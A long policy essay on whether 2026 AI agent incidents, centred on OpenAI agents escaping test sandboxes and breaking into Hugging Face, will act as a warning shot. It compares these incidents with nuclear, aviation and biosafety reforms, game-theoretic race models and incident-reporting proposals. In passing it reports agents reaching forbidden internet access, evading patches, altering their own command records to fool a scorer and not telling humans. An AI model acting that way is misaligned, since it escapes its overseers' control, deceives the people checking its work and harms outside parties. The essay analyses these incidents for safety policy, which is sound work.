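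lc did not expect a wise reaction. The model was the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included a war in the wrong country but also a lasting expansion of the security agencies. In lc's scenario, a large technology company releases an agent, people install it in infrastructure and military equipment, and a group of agents kills many people. Politicians compete to condemn the company, which shuts down its AI research, and Congress sets up a regulator like the one for medicines.

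One reader listed other differences between nuclear accidents and pandemics. For example, a country can prevent meltdowns at home by regulating its own reactors, but preparing for a pandemic is more complicated. lc conceded that this was a better explanation than the post's. The same reader agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strict rules, but worried that a small one was more likely and would not. The argument is therefore of little use for predicting the response to an event as small as the Hugging Face incident.

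*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay online by February 2026, makes an argument that depends less on the size of the disaster. It argues that governments are reactive by design and find it hard to justify rules against a danger nobody has seen. After a failure, campaigners can make the much easier request that governments respond to something that has happened. The essay quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

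In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Amodei called for frontier labs to slow down. This seems to fit the argument that small incidents prompt action, but the incidents may not have been the main reason for his call. Models had also become much more capable in the meantime, and his essay was largely about what agents might soon be able to do.

### Who would understand the warning?

Some campaigners think hoping for a warning shot is a mistake, because an event moves only people who already know what it would mean. One, the founder of a group that wants to pause AI development, imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines, decides that the patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators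 find the cause, most people have lost interest, and the rest may be debating whether hospitals should have kept such patients alive.

The campaigner's own warning shot was ChatGPT, although it killed nobody. The campaigner knew enough about language and computing to think that machines could not yet hold a conversation, and was shocked when ChatGPT could.

There is some evidence for this pessimism. In a forecasting study involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, sceptics put the risk of doom from AI at 0.1%. They expected to raise that only to 0.25% after a series of warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The rise is small because they started very low, but it still treats the disasters as about two and a half times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. That is nearly as strong as evidence that would take someone else from 10% to 25%. The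 sceptics may also have assumed that such disasters would provoke a strong public reaction and so reduce the remaining risk, in which case the small rise partly reflects their confidence in that reaction.

Defenders of the idea reply that policy changes in bursts. They would use quiet periods to draft proposals, get to know officials and protect their credibility, then act when an event gets everyone's attention. The campaigner agreed with all of that, so the two sides differ mainly on whether the event or the preparation matters more. *Warning shots*, an essay online by August 2026, is more hopeful. It argues that most people are inattentive rather than indifferent, so even a fairly harmless event like the Hugging Face incident can change opinion by drawing attention to the problem.

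*Warning shots for AI existential risk* tries to predict which events would lead to effective action. An event must be likely to happen, early enough to be useful, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must also attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development because of it, and somebody must have a workable policy ready.

The Hugging Face incident was easy to attribute, but it was hardly vivid, since no ordinary person lost anything they would miss. Vividness matters more than technical sophistication. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's billing systems in 2021, the company stopped its pipeline, Americans queued for petrol and the White House got involved. More sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 drew little attention outside the security profession.

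Turning against AI may be the hardest condition for a cyberattack to meet, because the obvious response is to buy more AI for defence.

### Could a warning make things worse?

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks a visible failure could make companies and governments act. But in a reply to *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, he wrote that nobody knows what would happen, and that a warning shot might well bring AGI closer rather than delay it. He was describing an event at least a tenth as shocking and deadly as the 11 September attacks, which would mean at least roughly 300 deaths. The 2026 agent incidents were far less severe.

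Bensinger mainly argues that a good outcome depends on getting many things right, while a shock changes only how frightened people are. Frightened people decide badly, and rules they make in a hurry are hard to undo. The countries with the strictest rules might also have the most careful developers, so the rules would help careless developers elsewhere. In 2022 he saw DeepMind as the front-runner and as one of the developers most willing to think about AI risk, and he expected any replacement to be worse. A fight over regulation could also turn AI researchers against safety work, or governments might conclude that AI is extremely powerful and decide to build more of it themselves.

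Another reply to lc adds that legislators could outlaw useful safety approaches by accident. Researchers might then treat safety as one more bureaucratic procedure and stop thinking about whether their work is right.

Bensinger guessed that a warning shot in 2023 would have an 85% chance of no major effect, a 12% chance of making the situation a lot worse and a 3% chance of making it a lot better. He called these numbers very unreliable. They also don't quite support his conclusion, because in the same exercise he supposed that AI had only a 1% chance of going well, and a bad reaction could lower that chance by at most one percentage point. The warning would help on average if a good reaction raised the chance above 5%. He accepts that a desperate enough world might have to gamble. His objection is stronger for people who think AI is already on a fairly good course.

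### Soares's test case

Nate Soares, Bensinger's colleague, thought the COVID-19 pandemic had already tested whether a visible failure would make governments act. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, recalls advising people in early 2021 to get governments to act sensibly on biological risk, as practice for AI. He focused on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly to study them. Few scientists do this work and no big industry depends on it, so restricting it after a pandemic should have been far easier than restricting AI. By his account, campaigners achieved "approximately nothing".

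lc's post contains an answer to this. The public never firmly blamed a laboratory for COVID-19, so the pandemic did not test what happens when there is a clear culprit. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Soares considered two other replies. One is that AI will need only modest help from governments, a view he said he didn't really understand. The other is that the people giving good advice were too junior in 2021 and will have more influence in 20 years. He had some sympathy for this, but that influence would largely come too late if AGI arrives in two to three years, as Hassabis now expects.

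Readers objected that Soares had drawn a general lesson from one case. Governments did act on the Y2K computer bug and track asteroids, and the United States paid to secure leftover Soviet weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme. One reader, who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain, had found it easy to influence. Another said that American activists normally allow six to ten years for a major reform, which is longer than Soares waited before giving up. The same reader said that an eight-year, $100 million campaign had helped Medicare win the power to negotiate drug prices.

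A defender of Soares answered that AGI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. This argument is reasonable for a permanent solution but less convincing for narrower steps, such as making companies report near misses or test new models offline.

Companies might also act without any new law. A reader of the post suggested that a warning could lead the top labs to agree to slow down, which might give safety researchers a couple more years. Another reader was running a prediction market on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, and it stood at 7%. That looks too low now that the heads of four big labs have endorsed a slowdown. However, lab heads aren't typical researchers, and an endorsement is easy for them to give.

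### Accidents as engineering knowledge

All these arguments treat an accident as a source of political will. Some people think accidents are useful mainly for what engineers can learn from them. Governments already want aircraft to be safe, so a crash investigation adds little to their motivation, but it shows in detail how a real failure happened, which theory cannot do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that rival aircraft makers pool their accident data, and suggests that AI companies and countries have a similar interest in sharing incident reports.

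Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that AI developers can learn in this way. *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. They argue that when an AI model misbehaves, the company instead retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

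The 2026 investigations got further than that. Anthropic restarted its models partway through the incidents and found which evidence changed their behaviour, and OpenAI traced much of the cheating to a training run that had rewarded it. But neither company found a specific fault comparable to the worn wire. Anthropic's engineers had learned enough to reduce the problem, though its newer models still did serious harm in some simulated runs.

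If the main benefit of an incident is what engineers learn from it, it can be valuable even when the public never hears of it. But engineers need time to use what they learn, and a company racing its competitors may not give them that time.

### Why fear may not slow a race

A visible failure could frighten every competitor in the race to AGI without slowing it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it changes what the competitors stand to win or lose relative to each other.

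In his model, two rivals are close to deploying AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. A safe AGI is worth *V*, and the follower gets a share *S* of that. The leader pays a cost *I* to deploy. The system is safe with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it isn't safe, the disaster costs each side *D*. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

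Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Both lines contain the same disaster term, (1 − *π*)*D*, because a disaster hurts the follower as much as the leader. Subtracting one line from the other cancels that term, so the advantage of leading is (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*, whatever the size of *D*.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 and has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 8, and the winner takes everything. After a warning shot, both sides come to believe that each would lose 1,000 in a disaster, rather than 200.

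| | Before the warning (*D* = 200) | After the warning (*D* = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | 80 − 40 − 8 = 32 | 80 − 200 − 8 = −128 |
| Follower's payoff | −40 | −200 |
| Advantage of leading | 72 | 72 |

After the warning, the leader expects to lose 128 by deploying. But a player who expects the rival to deploy anyway would lose 200 by following, so it deploys. Tan calls this the "suicide region", where AGI is valuable enough to make leading better than following, but not enough to justify the risk. In the example, leading beats following once AGI is worth more than 10, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only above 60 before the warning and 260 after it. The warning therefore widens the region without changing anyone's decision.

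A warning can even speed up the race. If each side thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 70% chance, the advantage of leading rises from 92 before the warning to 172 after it, because each side is more anxious to stop the other from deploying first. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk.

The paper opens with a 2023 statement, signed by Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies kept racing after they signed it. That fits the paper's model, but it is also consistent with the simpler explanation that the three men thought the risk was manageable.

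### When would a warning change the race?

The result depends most on the assumption that if one side holds back, the other will deploy. Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys, which would give both a payoff of zero. He thinks nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that holds its fire normally keeps the peace, so the prospect of a more terrible war makes it more cautious.

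The warning in the example does matter if both sides might wait. A player who waits loses 200 if the rival deploys and nothing if the rival also waits. After the warning, waiting is better than deploying as long as the chance that the rival will deploy is below 64%, which is 128 divided by 200. Before the warning, deploying had a positive payoff, so it was better than waiting even if the rival was certain to wait.

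Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, similarly found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes players who have not yet started to race, while his describes players who assume their rival will accelerate. So the dispute is about whether rivals trust each other. Reliable monitoring could build some trust, but Tan warns that it could also set off a final sprint when a player sees that its rival is about to win.

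A second assumption is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower received 45% of the prize in the example, leading would have no advantage. Today's market is not winner-takes-all, since Google fell months behind its rivals in 2026 and stayed in business. Tan is thinking of a later stage, when AGI gives one country or company overwhelming power, but nobody knows whether that would happen.

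The disaster must also harm both sides equally. If it meant a loss of 1,000 for the leader and only 500 for the follower, the leader's expected loss would be 128 and the follower's 100, so neither would want to go first. Limited accidents often harm one side more. A company whose agents break into a hospital faces lawsuits and loses customers, while its competitors don't. The cancellation therefore applies to the global catastrophe that a warning shot warns of, but not necessarily to the warning shot itself.

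Governments can deliberately make costs unequal. Tan proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. His formula charges the developer only when the system proves unsafe, so a penalty of 360 would be needed to remove the advantage of leading in the example. A penalty of 72 would be enough if the developer lost the money for *any* uncertified deployment, as he describes elsewhere in the paper. The penalty in his formula would have to be 2*D*, or 2,000, to make the leader take account of everyone's losses, because the disaster hits two players. He accepts that nobody could deposit twice the losses from global ruin, but smaller penalties would still help.

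The certification that Hassabis wants could have the same effect if it became compulsory and carried a large penalty, but while it is voluntary it does not change the payoffs.

Finally, Tan assumes that a warning changes people's estimate of how bad a disaster would be, but the 2026 incidents are better evidence of how *likely* one is. In the example, cutting the chance of safety from 80% to 40% reduces the advantage of leading from 72 to 32. Leading remains better unless the chance falls below 8%, so in a race without trust, even a very alarming incident might not be enough to make following the better choice.

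### Deciding on the response beforehand

The practical answer to most of these objections is to agree in advance which events will trigger which responses. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that people who decide early are less exposed to panic, pressure and motivated reasoning. They also don't yet know whose company or country the incident will embarrass.

Some AI developers already make "if-then commitments", promises to take certain measures if a model reaches a specified level of danger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes the tests behind them as tripwires rather than forecasts, which is useful because experts disagree widely about when dangerous AI will arrive. It argues that governments need something similar and should know, well before a model crosses a threshold, who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise.

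A company's rule should cover when work may restart as well as when it must stop. OpenAI, for example, could have kept its runs stopped until someone outside the research team had explained how the agents reached the internet. Such a rule will sometimes stop harmless work. If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, stopping makes sense whenever the chance of a real emergency is above about 2%.

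In May 2025, Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which lists about 400 research questions and gives high priority to emergency plans for AI developers and the US government. The Hugging Face incident a year later showed why several of these questions matter.

| Question in the agenda | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which warnings would convince which decision-makers? | OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, while some outside experts mainly blamed the test |
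| What early warning systems would allow a fast response? | OpenAI had alerts in May and June but began a broad investigation only on 19 July |
| What would a clear chain of command for a shutdown look like? | On-call staff advised in June that there was no need to stop the run |
| How can people make robust changes rather than "shallow, local patches"? | OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents set up a new message board the next day |

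Other questions are about events that have not happened yet, such as how to shut down an AI system that has copied itself onto outside computers, and whether there are several independent ways to switch off a data centre. Barnett and Scher also want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They ask who should control it, what should trigger each level of it, and whether an American president could legally halt AI development tomorrow. They favour an eventual halt, but a government that opposes one would still need most of these answers in an emergency.

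Members of the same team have since drafted a possible response. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving current, safe uses of AI alone. A government that wanted to act after a disaster could start from this text. Without a draft, it would probably do whatever was easiest.

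*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives another reason to prepare. It warns that if AI takes over AI research, society will have much less time to adapt, and it recommends keeping emergency plans for several scenarios, including loss of control.

People who have prepared a plan may be tempted to exaggerate weak evidence so they can use it, and each false alarm makes the next warning easier to dismiss. Barnett and Scher suggest staging safe demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, but sceptics can easily call a staged event contrived unless they have agreed beforehand that it would change their minds.

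A trigger that one company writes for itself is also weak, because the company can rewrite it under pressure and a rival can ignore it. If all the leading developers share a trigger that outsiders can check, each has a reason to expect the others to stop too. In the worked example, a shared trigger of this kind would make waiting the better choice by bringing the chance of a rival deploying below 64%.

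## What have small accidents led to in other fields?

In Dublin, Hassabis pointed to the nuclear sector and biology as models for AI. The history of nuclear power mostly supports the idea that a small accident can bring large changes. Biology supports it much less, since even a pandemic as large as COVID-19 left much of the preparation for a worse one undone.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a pump failure shut down a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission still ranks the accident as the most serious at an American commercial nuclear plant, but according to its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small amount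 of radiation that escaped had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was unharmed because it was running at only 9% of full power, much as Hassabis thinks limited capability kept AI agents from doing more harm in 2026. An engineer at the company that made both reactors urged it to alert its other customers, but no alert reached Three Mile Island.

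The response to the 1979 accident was much faster. Within two weeks, President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. It blamed people's attitudes and training more than equipment. Congress was questioning the commission's members on 31 October, according to U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident* (1979). The commission wanted the industry to set its own standards of excellence. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. INPO sends teams to examine its members' plants and shares the lessons from each plant's problems.

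After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and began to calculate explicit probabilities for different kinds of failure (Ortega, 2025, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*). The work took years. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* follows the new federal rules up to 1985, and the NRC's review of its progress ten years after the accident still listed unfinished actions. Kemeny's commission had also wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more power.

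The accident was only one cause of the decline in reactor building in the United States. Orders had collapsed earlier in the 1970s, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Many plants already under construction still opened, and the number of working reactors rose until 1990. But new rules made half-built plants costlier, and the NRC did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. AI companies, by contrast, have investors eager to pay for expansion, so a similar shock would probably slow them less.

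INPO may be a better model for the standards body Hassabis proposed in July than the financial regulator he chose. The industry funds it, and its members have a strong reason to police one another because an accident at one plant damages them all. But it has always worked alongside a regulator, the NRC, that can close a plant. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

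### Near-miss reporting in American aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

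The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, began asking for reports of such events in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names before sharing a report. The FAA waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The system has received about two million reports.

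Recording near misses doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, then found 85 close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years of existing records. The FAA restricted the helicopter route only after the collision.

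Such records can also be hard to interpret. Georgetown University describes an analysis of how often aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had 21 cases, the most of the four airports listed, but that was only about one in 12,000 encounters between aircraft. Memphis had five cases, or one in 3,300. The researchers ask whether Atlanta's close calls indicate danger or controllers and pilots who handle dense traffic well. The same question would apply to a lab that reported many blocked escapes from its sandboxes.

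AI developers could copy NASA's role fairly easily. Staff at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access weeks before the Hugging Face incident. If they could have reported it confidentially to an outside body with no power to punish them, someone who understood its importance might have learned of it. That person would still have needed a way to make the company stop.

### COVID-19 and research on dangerous viruses

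In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out anthrax they had failed to kill, potentially exposing about 75 colleagues. Weeks later, a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. Nobody fell ill in either case. By October, the White House had paused federal funding for new gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause lasted until December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it.

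COVID-19 has killed more than seven million people by official counts. It was still a warning, because it killed only a small fraction of the people it infected, and a future virus could be far deadlier. Scientists produced vaccines within a year.

Governments did less to prepare for the next pandemic. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion on preparedness over seven to ten years, and in 2022 it asked for $88 billion over five. Congress enacted neither plan, though it created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed talks on one of its central parts, which covers sharing virus samples and the benefits of research on them. The United States had already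 announced it was leaving the organisation.

Rules on risky virus research took almost as long. The White House published a stricter policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and asked for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the administration missed that deadline. Soares's 2022 claim that campaigners had achieved almost nothing in this area was therefore about right at the time but is too strong now.

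Two harmless lapses led to a pause in about four months, while a pandemic that killed millions took five years to lead to a comparable one. The lapses happened in the government's own laboratories, so the blame was clear and the remedy simple, whereas people still dispute where COVID-19 came from.

### When does an event change policy?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible and harmful event that moves a problem up the policy agenda. Thomas Birkland, who has studied such events since the 1990s, adds that they are fairly rare, that they can reveal future harm as well as cause immediate harm, and that officials and the public learn of them at almost the same time. The Hugging Face incident fits most of this description, although OpenAI's staff had known about parts of it for weeks. COVID-19 fits less well, because it spread over months and did damage for years.

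Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, the book found that more damage and more news coverage generally go with more attention to the problem, but the politics of each field strongly affect what happens next. In a paper for an MIT course, Mowl writes that earthquakes had a broad, cohesive group of experts who used each one to argue for preventing damage, while hurricanes had no group as strong and the debate after them was mainly about relief. When someone is to blame, as with oil spills and nuclear accidents, much depends on which explanation of the cause prevails.

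The same accident can lead to different responses in different countries. *Radioactive reversal?* (2017) notes that Germany turned against nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, while China, Russia and France did not. Responding to one threat can also leave a country less prepared for another. In his 2006 book *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland found that the shift in focus after the attacks of 11 September 2001 contributed to the decline in disaster management that Hurricane Katrina exposed four years later.

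*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes a focusing event as opening a "window of opportunity", after which someone still has to get a policy adopted. How long that takes varies greatly. The table adds cases from Ortega's paper to those above.

| Event | Deaths | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry nuclear plant fire, 1975 | None | New fire safety rules | About 5 years |
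| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | INPO | Under 9 months |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | About 3,000 | Standards for stronger cockpit doors | 4 months |
| Colgan Air crash, 2009 | 50 | Co-pilots need 1,500 hours of flying experience | Over 4 years |
| Anthrax and smallpox lapses, 2014 | None | Pause in funding for some virus research | About 4 months |

Something changed in all of these cases, so they don't show how often accidents lead to no reform. Among them, the delay does not depend much on the number of deaths. Most of the quick changes were ones that a single body could make on its own authority or that hardly anyone opposed. Hassabis's suggestion that labs first test new models offline is like the quick changes, because each lab could adopt it immediately. A compulsory certificate would need the kind of detailed rule that took four or five years after Browns Ferry and the Colgan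 crash.

AI, like earthquake safety, has an organised group of experts who want to prevent harm, but many of the AI experts work for the companies they want to restrain. AI incidents also have competing explanations. If officials conclude that the Hugging Face incident came from a badly designed test, they will ask for better sandboxes, but if they blame how companies train agents, they may regulate training.

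### Why near misses reassure people

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have long studied how people react to near misses, in which only chance prevents a disaster. In the first study in their 2008 paper, *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both very differently from the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

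Experts showed this effect too. Dillon and Tinsley, with Matthew Cronin of George Mason University, asked members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters how much flood insurance they would buy. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss chose less, and some chose none, Newswise reported. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. In a 2012 paper, the same three researchers found a similar pattern for cruises in hurricane season and for deep-water oil drilling, according to the abstract in Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

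How people interpret a near miss makes a large difference to how they respond. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if people see it as a disaster the system avoided, and "vulnerable" if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. People who see it the first way take fewer precautions. Sandman (2014), a specialist in risk communication, points out that describing an event as a narrow escape mostly just prevents false reassurance, leaving people about as cautious as those who had heard of no near miss. One experiment in Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) fits his account. People who learned of a harmless near miss protected themselves less than people who had heard nothing, and less than people who had heard of one with visible bad effects. The harmless near miss had made them more optimistic in general, but not fonder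 of taking risks.

Sandman thinks the reassurance can be rational. A safety engineer who already knows that one lapse in five causes an accident has no reason to be reassured by ten harmless lapses, but someone who doesn't know the rate does. Suppose a worker thinks it equally likely that one lapse in five or one in a hundred causes an accident. The worker should initially put the chance that the next lapse causes an accident at 10.5%, then lower it to about 3% after ten harmless lapses.

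That calculation works only if the next lapse resembles the earlier ones. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, several shuttles had come back with damage to the rubber seals in their booster rockets, and their safe returns reassured managers. *Challenger* then launched in much colder weather, which stiffened the seals. With AI, the conditions change whenever a lab trains a stronger model, so harmless incidents with weak agents are poor evidence that incidents with stronger agents will also be harmless.

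Most of these experiments used imaginary situations, and studies of real ones have had more mixed results. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that residents saw less risk after the fire but intended to take more precautions. Dillon also cites research on Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after many people there had evacuated. That false alarm had only a minor effect on whether they evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year.

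### What "not that major" does

The experiments suggest that Hassabis described the incidents in a risky way. Dillon thinks near misses change behaviour mainly by making a hazard's consequences seem milder, not by making the hazard seem less likely, and "not that major" is a statement about consequences. Hassabis's reason was that the systems are still weak, not that anyone handled the incidents well, so it isn't quite the resilient interpretation, but it doesn't describe a narrow escape either.

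Hassabis could have described one accurately, since the damage at Hugging Face stayed small largely by luck. He did warn that later incidents could be major, and listeners who hear the whole sentence may take that part more seriously. But headlines and summaries often keep only half of a sentence.

Nobody has tested how regulators or AI executives respond to either wording. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes the nearest evidence, a study by Peter Madsen and colleagues in which NASA recognised more of its near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. The term a lab's chair uses for an incident may therefore matter most to the lab's own staff, who decide whether to report the next odd log entry.

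### Reporting events that caused no harm

Older industries avoid some of this argument by listing the events operators must report, whether or not anyone thinks they were serious. Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares American rules in three fields.

| Field | A reportable event that harmed nobody | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Something that could have disabled a backup cooling system, even if the plant did not need it | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity |
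| Genetic engineering | An organism escapes containment, for example in a spill | 24 hours |
| Aviation | A fire in flight, or a crew member too ill to work | Immediately |

In 2024 the owner of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment building had not worked for eight hours. That building matters only if the reactor core melts, and there was no sign that it would. The industry reserves the term "near miss" for internal faults and errors that raise the risk of core damage enough for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to send an inspection team, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*. So operators report a wide range of faults, and the regulator picks out the dangerous ones.

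Ortega's proposal adapts this approach to AI. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that document. The developer would have to report each incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

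The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and its records to find the cause, and order every relevant developer to fix similar weaknesses. In American aviation, the NTSB investigates and the FAA makes the rules. Ortega would give one agency both powers, which is quicker but could leave it investigating failures of its own rules.

The definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega's is easier to apply, because staff on call at night may not know what is plausible but can check whether an event contradicts a written claim. The escalation criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested depend on how serious an event is, whereas Ortega's definition depends only on whether the developer was wrong. He concedes that companies could reduce their reporting by claiming as little as possible, so he suggests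 that the agency review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims.

The proposal's biggest gap, which Hassabis's July plan shares, is that it covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed most of the Hugging Face incident. Ortega says that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. If OpenAI had been required to claim that its sandboxes kept agents off the internet, the claim would have failed in late May, when staff noticed forbidden access. A government agency would have known of the failure roughly six weeks before the break-in.

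### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear plants and airliners stay in service for decades, so a rule that takes five years to write still applies to most of the machines that prompted it. ChatGPT did not exist five years before the Hugging Face incident, so AI rules have to describe results, such as keeping a test model off the internet. Rules about a particular model or technique would be out of date before they took effect. Some of the older fields' faster practices would still apply to AI, including reporting incidents within 24 hours and sharing lessons between competitors.

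The handful of labs at the frontier could set up something like INPO more easily than dozens of power companies did. But more labs may reach the frontier, and anyone can download an open model, unlike a reactor, and run it without joining such a body. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where many laboratories around the world can do dangerous work and one country's funding rules do not apply in others.

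The hazards in these older fields also behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, though people may conceal a cracked pipe or a spill. AI agents, however, have already altered records of their own commands to fool an automated scorer. Aviation relies on the people closest to a near miss to report it, and pilots do so because reporting protects them. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents themselves were closest, and none of them alerted a human.

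## How was the warning received, and what has been done since the incidents?

Hassabis's remark was widely reported, but almost no one replied to it. The incidents had more effect. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training, the European Commission had questioned both companies, and California had sued OpenAI. Most of these responses began before he spoke. Few are binding, and the labs kept releasing stronger models.

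### Reactions in Dublin

No researcher, critic or politician seems to have answered the remark in public. News reports mostly placed it beside statements made at the summit by Brad Smith of Microsoft and Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission, but neither was replying to Hassabis. The Irish Times (2026) asked in an editorial on the day of the remark who controls the machines, and called the questions raised by AI's acceleration "real, serious and potentially existential". Two days later, Kitson (2026), in *Dublin declares AI is a good thing*, predicted that the summit would be remembered for "one thing", a six-point declaration on how Europe will approach AI.

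Two things probably explain the lack of replies. OpenAI had called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot seven weeks earlier, so the description was no longer news, and people who disliked Hassabis's ideas about regulation had already criticised them in July. The silence is weak evidence about his influence, because officials who heard him could have taken the warning seriously without saying so.

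Before the summit, on 12 October, Smith complained that AI faces fewer safety rules than milk or washing machines, according to Revell's *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (2026), and called for global regulation with emergency brakes and incident reports. The next day he urged governments and companies to "act with urgency", AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026). In Dublin he said that rogue AI behaviour had made 2026 a "sobering year" and asked for safety laws that keep up with innovation. He also told other companies to get over their aversion to regulation, according to The News International.

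Smith uses "safety brake" to mean a built-in way for people to shut down or slow an AI system, especially one that controls critical infrastructure. Microsoft had already asked for such brakes in 2023. A brake helps only if someone uses it, and OpenAI could have stopped its test runs in June, but its on-call staff saw no need. Smith's request for incident reports may therefore be more useful, since a report could have brought the early alerts to someone outside the company.

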